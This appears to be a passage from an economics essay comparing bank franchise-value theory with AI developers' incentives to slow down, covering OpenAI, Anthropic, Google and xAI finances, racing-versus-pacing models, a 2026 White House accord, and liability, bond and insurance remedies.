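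Insured depositors kept lending to insolvent thrifts, but a struggling developer has to raise money from investors who could lose all of it. If they refuse, it has to buy less computing power, which may slow it down even if its managers want to gamble. But new shareholders also profit if a gamble succeeds, and limited liability protects them from paying for most of the harm if it fails, so they may well approve of the gamble.

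### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its operating loss for the quarter was larger, at $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Dina also reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash over the year.

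Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and the shares it gives to staff, Anthropic made a profit equal to 15 percent of revenue.

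| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (end of October) |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Spending commitments to the end of 2030, mostly for computing | $750 billion | $452 billion |

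Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's valuation comes from a funding round in early November that raised $11 billion, which would cover about three months of cash use at the year's average rate. Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, and also gives the figure for its computing commitments.

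Anthropic has less reason to worry about running out of money. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of 2026, by Sacra's figures, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. It raised another $81 billion in its initial public offering in November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading.

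Very little of that value comes from profits that Anthropic already earns. At its third-quarter margin, it earns about $10 billion a year. If that profit continued forever without growing, it would be worth about $100 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or 6 percent of the company's market value. OpenAI has no current profit, so all of its value, like the rest of Anthropic's, depends on profits that investors expect later.

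The 94 percent figure may overstate how much of Anthropic's value depends on speed. Its current profit is low partly because it spends heavily on future models, and some of its growth may come from customers it already has. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Some of them have probably built Anthropic's models into their own software and would find it troublesome to switch. But a developer can't protect even these profits if it stops training new models, because its product would soon be outdated.

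### How quickly rivals catch up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many companies can run such a model and sell access to it, so the price of access tends to fall towards the cost of the computing power used to run it.

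A lead of a few months adds little franchise value. At a 10% discount rate, a profit of $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion if it lasts forever, but only about $2.5 billion if rivals compete it away after three months. A developer's secure profits must therefore come from something that lasts longer than its lead, such as customers' trust, switching costs or cheaper computing power.

Customers do seem to respond to price. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, the head of a technology company, who called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue kept growing after these warnings, so customers were not leaving in large numbers.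 But it had overtaken OpenAI in business customers only in April, and it could lose that lead as quickly as it gained it.

### Bills that make waiting expensive

Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and supporting infrastructure. About $71 billion falls due within a year and $452 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue. Under some of the contracts, it has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

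OpenAI's commitments are heavier still. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, they come to $150 billion a year, three times its annualised revenue. Both companies have to grow to pay their bills. Trout's worry about owners who fear low earnings more than an accident applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which could pay next year's commitments from the money it already has.

Anthropic has also told investors that its future depends on speed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company had to publish before selling shares, concludes that its core plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. By this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The plan's value belongs in the second row of the first table, among the profits that only an early developer can win.

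### Google and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the strongest claim to secure profits. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned more than $100 billion in 2025 on about $400 billion of revenue, most of it from advertising. Alphabet doesn't report its AI models' profits separately, but it can pay for the models without repeatedly raising money from investors.

However, these profits may not make Google careful about AI. An accident with one of its models could lead to lawsuits and restrictions on the model without ending its search business. In that case, protecting search profits would give its owners no reason to prevent the accident. AI also competes with search. If people ask a chatbot questions they used to type into Google, the company could lose search profits by moving too slowly, so trying to protect them might lead it to hurry.

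xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is in a weaker position. Bloomberg reported that it lost about $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. It has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes a reported contract, disclosed in SpaceX's own filing, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's computing power. That is $15 billion a year of income that doesn't depend on xAI's own models. The contract gives xAI a reason to keep its data centres running, but it also leaves xAI with less computing power for the race.

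xAI's owners also have much more to lose than its own results suggest. ABC News put SpaceX's market value at about $1.95 trillion in November, and much of that comes from rockets and satellites. If courts held SpaceX responsible for a disaster at xAI, the owners would have a strong reason to be careful. But if an accident cost SpaceX only its AI business, xAI might behave like the laggard in the example, with a rich parent company to finance it.

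### How a high valuation can pay for a larger bet

Investors' optimism lets a developer raise money by giving up only a small share of itself. OpenAI gave up less than 1 percent for its $11 billion. At its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, raising the same sum would have required giving up nearly 4 percent. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling about 5 percent of its shares. In the model of Martynova and colleagues, a bank with a profitable core business can borrow more for a risky side investment. Similarly, a developer with a high valuation can buy more computing power for its next model.

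The comparison is closest for the computing commitments. A shareholder in a developer knowingly accepts some of its risks, but a supplier that builds a data centre on the promise of twenty years of payments is more like a bank's lender, and bears part of the loss if the developer fails. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google's cloud business alone, so Google, one of its main rivals, would suffer if Anthropic failed.

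But buying computing power isn't reckless in itself. A developer can use it to test models as well as to train them, and one with plenty of cash can afford to wait. We can't tell from banking theory which effect is stronger, because a bank in Martynova and colleagues' model can use the extra money only for a bad bet.

### Anthropic slows down

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

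Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, and that dozens had already moved.

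This is roughly what the franchise value argument predicts for a company with cash and customers worth keeping. The timing also fits. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors in October that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and it delayed its own training only in the month it raised $81 billion. The quarterly accounts fit less well, because Anthropic acted after its operating profit had turned into a loss.

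The size of this sacrifice matters, and it is disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the postponed training run can start with better methods.

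The 14-day wait could matter more, because each new model would otherwise start speeding up work on the next one immediately. The same forecasters expect that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping.

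If the forecasters are right, Anthropic lost little of its lead by delaying training, so even a company with few secure profits might have agreed to the delay. The pause in releases and the transfer of staff are better evidence of restraint, because they deprive Anthropic of sales and skilled people it could have used to compete.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which added about $260 billion to its value. If investors had expected the delay to lose Anthropic the race, the price should have fallen. But we can't tell from one day's price what they thought of the delay, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend and the shares had been trading below their first day's close.

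### What rivals did

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month Anthropic had planned to start training. We'd expect this from a company that is losing money and has just missed its revenue targets. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to "pace", and releasing a model doesn't show that its developer tested it too little.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded developers' safety practices, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. xAI's low grade fits the idea that weaker companies are less careful. But if secure profits made developers careful, Google should have come first, and it did slightly worse than two companies with far less secure profits. The grades are also a year old, so they don't reflect Anthropic's delays.

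### Too few companies to compare

Demsetz and colleagues could compare more than 100 banks, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they differ in many ways besides their profits.

Anthropic's legal structure alone could explain its delay. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh its stated purpose and the people it affects against its shareholders' financial interests. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a special share that carries no right to profits. These people could slow the company down because they fear a disaster, even if that made its shares less valuable.

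Outside pressure may also have played a part. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A developer that depends on researchers who care about safety may slow down to keep them.

The causation may also run the other way, from care to profit. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that the same is sometimes true of customers. If so, Anthropic could be careful and profitable even if its profits gave it no reason to be careful. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

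A better test would use a change in profits that the developers didn't cause, as Duque Gabriel and colleagues did with interest rates. A cheap new open-weight model might force some developers to cut their prices much more than others. If those developers then spent less time testing their next models, and the others did not, lost profits would be a plausible reason. Researchers would need records of how long each company tested each model, and more companies than the industry has now.

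## When one developer's disaster would ruin the others

An AI developer can't fully protect its future profits by being careful, because a rival's disaster might end them anyway. Governments might shut down the whole industry afterwards, or the damage might be so great that few customers would be left. Banks face a similar danger when a panic spreads. But a bank that survives can also profit from a rival's failure, which gives it an extra reason to be careful.

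### Outlasting a rival

In *Last bank standing*, Perotti and Suarez (2002) model banks whose franchise value depends on how much competition they expect later. If the authorities encourage solvent banks to take over failed ones, the survivors face fewer rivals and earn larger rents. A bank that makes speculative loans may not survive to collect those rents, so each bank has a reason to lend carefully and outlast the others.

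In a 2001 working paper version, Perotti and Suarez find that having few banks in the market today doesn't reduce speculative lending and may even increase it. A temporary fall in competition after a bank fails is much better at reducing it, because only banks that are still solvent benefit. The authorities can let new banks in later, weighing the harm from weaker competition against the gain in stability.

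Rivals are more likely to fail when they are taking risks, so that is when the reward matters most. A bank in this model therefore has more reason to be careful when others gamble. In Repullo's model, by contrast, gambling banks bid up deposit rates until prudence is no longer profitable for any bank.

### When failure spreads

Careful banks can also suffer when another bank fails. They may have lent money to the failed bank, or their own depositors may panic and withdraw their savings. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, customers withdrew about $100 billion from First Republic, a Californian bank whose borrowers nearly always repaid but whose low-rate mortgages had lost value as interest rates rose. Regulators closed First Republic on 1 May and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase, which expected to gain about $2.6 billion from the deal.

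Suppose the bank in Hellmann and colleagues' model pays 6 percent on deposits. For each 100 of deposits, it earns 2 a year if it is prudent or 4.8 on average if it gambles, but a gamble has a 20 percent chance of closing it.

Hellmann and colleagues didn't consider how a rival's failure would affect this bank. The last two columns of the table use invented figures to extend their model to a rival with a 10 percent chance of failing each year. In one, the surviving bank takes over the rival's customers and earns 5 a year for five years, then 2 a year once a new, safer rival has opened. In the other, the rival's failure permanently ends both banks' profits.

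| For each 100 of deposits | Rival never fails | Survivor gains the rival's customers | Rival's failure ruins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from gambling this year | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Value of staying prudent, V | 20 | 25.8 | 10.5 |
| Expected loss of franchise value | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| The bank's choice | Prudent | Prudent | Gamble |

The risk of shared ruin affects the bank in the same way as impatience. The bank already values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's, and now it has only a 0.9 chance of surviving to earn it. Together these give a discount factor of 0.81, so V is 2/(1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. The bank's own business hasn't changed, but it has so much less to protect that it gambles. Even a 3 percent yearly chance of shared ruin would have been enough to make it gamble.

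One bank's gambling can also make the other more likely to gamble. If the rival gambles too, the yearly chance that it ruins both rises to 20 percent, and the expected loss from gambling falls to about 1. If both banks are prudent, neither fails and each has good reason to stay prudent. Two equally profitable banks could therefore both be prudent or both gamble, depending on what each expects of the other.

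### Which accidents would ruin the whole AI industry

After a fairly small accident, customers might move to another developer, as Arthur Andersen's clients moved to other accounting firms. A developer with a good safety record would then gain from its rival's carelessness, like the surviving bank in Perotti and Suarez's model.

A larger accident could turn governments against the whole industry. When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and decided to close the rest by 2022, though their owners had nothing to do with the accident. If an AI disaster provoked a similar response, careful developers would lose their businesses along with the one responsible. A loss of control over a very capable model might ruin every developer even if no government acted.

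The threat of a rival's disaster is therefore most likely to weaken a developer's caution when the disaster could be very large. A government could preserve some of the reward for caution by closing only the developer at fault and letting safer rivals take over its customers. But if other developers were using the same dangerous methods, the government might have to stop them too.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

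The bank in the example can't do anything about its rival's risks, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can influence each other's risks. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to make its technology more capable, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than a firm's technology can advance at full speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and one disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

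A firm with capability A₁ and a rival with capability A₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

Here α measures how much the firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. The firms can race, which means that both always go at full speed, or they can pace, which means that they keep level with safety knowledge. If g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed, and λ is the danger of racing expressed as a constant yearly rate, there are three possibilities:

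| Danger of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

When both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β) a year. If the danger is smaller than that, racing makes both richer on average, so neither has a reason to pace. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α a year, so it will slow down alone only if the danger is even larger.

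Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress adds 40 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's progress subtracts 20, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The limits are then 10 and 20 percent a year. The next table shows each firm's value as a multiple of its current yearly profit, assuming a danger of 15 percent a year whenever capability is ahead of safety knowledge and a discount rate of 30 percent.

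| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces forever | 5 | 2.2 |
| Firm races forever | 6.7 | 4 |

Both firms are better off if both hold back than if both race. But each would do better still by racing while the other held back, so restraint lasts only if each expects the other to speed up in response. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can be enough to restrain both firms without government intervention.

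The same two firms could race or pace, so the fear of losing profits doesn't determine how careful they will be. Neither does the size of their profits, since doubling both firms' profits leaves the limits unchanged, just as doubling the contested profits made no difference in the earlier example. The limits change if one firm's progress takes more profit from its rival. Raising β from 20 to 30 points lowers the first limit from 10 to 5 percent, because the firms then gain less from racing together and can sustain pacing at a lower level of danger.

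Unlike in the bank example, shared ruin also has the advantage that a firm can partly rely on its rival to avoid a disaster, because the rival would lose its profits too. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms see the danger and know that a disaster would end their profits. A firm that thinks, even wrongly, that the danger is below the first limit will race.

### Racing in secret

In the basic model, each firm immediately sees how capable its rival has become. In practice, a developer may use a powerful AI system internally for months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system and deploying it. The rival sees the new system only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the system begins to earn profits and create danger.

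A firm that breaks away during this delay builds a lead before its rival can respond. The rival may then start racing, but it can't take back the lead. The table shows the results of Fudenberg and Koh's formulas for the same invented firms.

| Danger of racing, per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 8 percent | Pacing can't last at all |
| 11 percent | About 6 months |
| 15 percent | About 3 years |
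| 20 percent or more | Any delay |

When the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, a few months of secrecy can ruin the arrangement. Even when the danger is 20 percent or more, secrecy means the firms may both race if each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside group such as METR track it from inside the company. A developer would lose some privacy, but its rivals would have less reason to suspect it of racing in secret.

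### Separating the prize from the shared danger

The developers in Gan's model race for two reasons. A developer that speeds up is more likely to take the commercial prize from its rivals, and it ignores the profits those rivals would lose if it caused a disaster that ruined every developer. Gan removes each reason in turn to see how much it contributes to the racing.

The comparison is with a common rule that sets one pace for everyone and maximises the developers' combined profits.

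| Three developers | Computing power spent on capability | Time to the most advanced AI in the model | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts its rivals' losses as its own | 3.1% | – | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the effect of speed on the prize closes about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if developers still ignore their rivals' losses, but only the last 39 percent if they already count them. The order of the two changes matters because a developer that ignores two equal rivals counts only a third of the danger it creates, so the prize and every other reward for speed have three times as much influence on its decision. On average across the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

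With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average falls to 44 percent, so the neglect of rivals' losses matters slightly more than the prize. Gan builds part of the result into the model by setting the strength of competition for the prize so that spending on capability comes to 50 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition for the prize produces that level of spending. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were between 5 and 10 percent, though these weren't estimates for a full-speed race.

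Unlike the bank in the example, a developer in Gan's model doesn't become less careful just because a rival becomes more dangerous. The developer receives its profits only at the end of the race, so a rival's disaster would also destroy its gains from rushing. The bank collects its gambling profit this year, before its rival can ruin it. A developer that needs quick sales to keep its investors may be more like the bank, while one that mainly wants to win a distant market may be more like Gan's developers.

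Even the common rule leaves a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, a risk taken so that the developers receive their profits sooner. The rule is based only on the developers' own losses, and one that also included the harm to outsiders would presumably be stricter.

### What one careful developer can achieve

If one of Gan's three developers slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power that they use for capability from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Anthropic's recent delays were far milder, so Gan's results give little reason to expect them to reduce the risk much unless other developers follow.

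When one of three developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Larger secure profits give a developer more reason to be careful, but they can also make it less likely to slow down when its rivals do.

### Competition policy

A common rule would require competitors to jointly limit their research, which could violate antitrust law. Under Gan's formula, a single developer would choose the same slow pace that the rule would set, because it would have no rivals to race and would bear all of the industry's losses. This result is close to the competition-fragility view, although the developer would still ignore harm to outsiders.

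Gan's model supports treating agreements about research speed and safety standards differently from agreements about prices or output, but Gan doesn't recommend creating a monopoly. American guidance already lets the Justice Department weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition. But the model leaves out prices and customer demand, so Gan can't show that a joint slowdown would be harmless to customers. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the rents of established firms.

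In Gan's model, developers can also reach the common pace by all publishing their findings about capability immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research affects the danger and the timing of profits equally for all of them. This works however small the remaining profits are, because rushing only brings a developer the same profits a little sooner. Real developers would probably publish late or keep some research private, which would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals could also use the findings.

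### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan, who quotes from its text, describes four commitments. Each company will set up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. It will also hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

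The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

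Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it doesn't limit how much computing power developers spend on capability. Its audits could still make models safer. If they led every developer to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Developers would partly offset this by raising the share they spend on capability to 75 percent, taking computing power from customers' use of their models. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

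Trump told reporters that the AI companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies have a financial reason to do so if one company's disaster could ruin them all, but less reason if they expect to gain the customers of a company that fails.

They would also need to know what their rivals were building. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a developer could still race without its rivals knowing. Auditors would shorten the delay that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they told all the signatories how capable each company's internal models were. The companies have promised to hold regular meetings to set safety standards, where they could share this information, but Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

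## Other ways to put a developer's money at risk

Protecting a firm's profits is one way to give its owners something to lose, but bank regulators now use it much less than they once did. They rely mainly on making owners put in enough capital and on sending supervisors to check on the bank. Both seem to have helped in the Great Depression. Mitchener (2005), in *Bank Supervision, Regulation, and Instability During the Great Depression*, found that fewer banks suspended business where capital requirements were stricter and where supervisors had the power to liquidate a bank.

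Governments could also make the owners of AI developers risk more of their own money. Most such measures work only if the law makes developers pay for the harm they cause. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. But there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent does damage.

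### Minimum assets

The simplest rule would bar any firm with too few assets to pay for much of the harm it could cause. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), such a rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would have taken the least care. It doesn't make anyone else more careful, and it also excludes some people whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement is lower than the full harm. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh find that when precautions make an accident smaller instead of less likely, it can be best to ban everyone who couldn't pay for the full harm.

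A firm can also respond by raising money from its owners, which gives them more to lose. Evans and Gilpatric modelled firms' fear of bankruptcy and preferred minimum asset requirements to insurance for this kind of firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* objects that a firm that must close when its assets fall below a minimum is closer to closing than one that is free to spend them. Under such a rule, an AI start-up already worried about running out of money might take even less care.

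### When the extra money makes owners more careful

Like a bank's capital requirement, a rule that makes a developer set money aside gives the owners more to lose in a disaster but lowers their future profits. No published work seems to compare the two effects for AI, but the earlier condition for restraint can be extended to do so. Suppose the developer must hold K in safe assets, which it would lose in a disaster. If this money costs the owners c a year more than it earns, and they discount the future at r, the rule lowers franchise value by cK/r. They now hold back from an early release if

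g ≤ p[s(V − cK/r) + A + K].

As before, g is the gain from releasing early, p is the added chance of disaster, s is the chance that a disaster ends the business, and A is the other money that courts can reach. The rule makes the owners more careful if sc is less than r.

The table uses the earlier developer, with a gain of $2 billion, a franchise worth $500 billion and $20 billion of other assets and insurance. The new rule makes it hold another $50 billion, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

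| Yearly cost of the money | Chance that a disaster ends the business | Largest added risk accepted without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.37% |
| 6% | 20% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.43% |
| 21% | 20% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Holding the money in government debt costs the owners 6 percent a year if the debt pays 4 percent and they could earn 10 percent elsewhere. At that cost, the rule always makes them more careful, but at 21 percent it makes them less careful if a disaster has more than about a 48 percent chance of ending the business. A developer that investors distrusted might have to pay that much, but Anthropic probably would not after its large share sale.

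The rule helps most when the business would probably survive a disaster, which is when franchise value gives the owners the least reason to be careful. But the calculation leaves out competition between developers. Money held in government debt can't buy computing power, and $50 billion is more than OpenAI expected to use up in all of 2026. A rule that left a developer far behind its rivals could give it a reason to gamble.

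### Bonds that the owners forfeit

The economists Hasman and Samartín have proposed a similar surety bond for banks. As Hospitality Net's *Competition vs Cooperation* explains, a bank's investors would put part of their capital into a safe asset, such as government debt. They would receive the returns while the bank did well and lose the asset if the bank went bankrupt. Using a theoretical model, Hasman and Samartín argue that this would work better than a capital requirement alone and would not reduce competition. The surety bonds that Texas required of oil producers have a better record in practice, but they relied on outside insurers.

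A government could make an AI developer forfeit its bond after any accident that caused more than a stated amount of harm, even if the company stayed solvent. Officials would still have to decide how much harm the developer had caused. But they would find it easier to take the bond than to close the company, because hospitals and banks could keep using its models. So the owners would have more reason to believe a threat to take the bond than a threat to close the company.

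### Making shareholders pay twice

Another approach is to collect the money only after a failure. From 1865 to 1937, shareholders in American national banks had double liability. If a bank failed, a shareholder who had paid $100 for shares at face value could lose that money and owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. Many states had the same rule for the banks they chartered, but some kept ordinary limited liability.

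*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared states with and without double liability. Banks with double liability took less risk, but the rule did not guarantee stability when the whole financial system was in trouble. States with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times and fewer in crises, especially in 1930.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) found a clearer benefit in the Great Depression. It compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states. Banks with limited liability were 29 percent more likely to close, suspend business, be taken over or need new capital to replace losses than those whose shareholders had greater liability. The researchers used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to check that local slumps weren't responsible.

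Capital can keep a bank open by absorbing its losses, but money from double liability arrives only after the bank has failed. The difference must therefore come from how people behaved. The owners may have made riskier loans or gambled after their first losses, though depositors may have been quicker to withdraw money from banks they trusted less. Other studies of double liability have had mixed results. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a change to double liability, which would offset some of the added safety.

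The money was also hard to collect. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) reports that officials demanded $181 million from shareholders and received $95 million, or 52 percent. Some insiders made sham sales of their shares to associates who couldn't pay. Courts did stop shareholders from using a holding company to avoid liability. A similar rule could reach an AI developer that moved a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

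More than 40 percent of all national bank charters ended in voluntary liquidation. Some researchers think double liability led owners to close weak banks while they could still repay their depositors. Those owners had some warning of failure, but an AI developer might get none before an accident.

With double liability for AI developers, nobody would have to set money aside in advance, though investors would want a higher return for the added risk. But the owners would pay only if the company failed. Suppose the shareholders of the developer in the table owed up to another $100 billion and the authorities could collect half. If a disaster had a one in five chance of ending the business, the largest risk the owners would accept would fall only from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. A $50 billion bond that they were sure to forfeit after a disaster would lower it to 1.2 percent.

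The losses might also fall on people who don't control the developer. Bank managers in the Depression usually owned many of their bank's shares, but Anthropic's founders have much of their voting power through a share with no right to profits. Congress let double liability lapse partly because of resentment that many shareholders with no say in running the banks had to pay during the Depression.

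### When insurers could make developers safer

Compulsory insurance can make a judgment-proof firm pay for risk before an accident happens. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person would pay $1,000 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points then saves $500 on the premium, whereas without insurance it would save $100 in expected damages.

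Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see the precautions people take and lower their premiums accordingly. Otherwise it can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for harm they would have paid for themselves. Even someone an accident would bankrupt anyway has less to lose after paying the premium. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum asset requirement when insurers can observe care, but may be worse when they can't.

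According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages. Insurers can help most with rare disasters that harm third parties, since customers already press firms to prevent everyday errors. Premiums alone wouldn't remove the advantage of being first. Insurers would also have to set safety rules, inspect developers, fund research or refuse cover. An insurer has no stake in which of the developers it insures wins the race, so it could require the same minimum precautions from all of them.

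Insurers have sometimes encouraged safety. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes a fire insurer founded in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points to the institute that American car insurers fund to rate the safety of cars. But insurers have also charged too little for risk to win business, much as competing banks do when they gamble.

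In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout therefore recommends that the law require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialist insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. The law would also stop a developer from insuring itself through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout thinks this would work best if victims didn't have to prove fault and the law made clear which company was liable.

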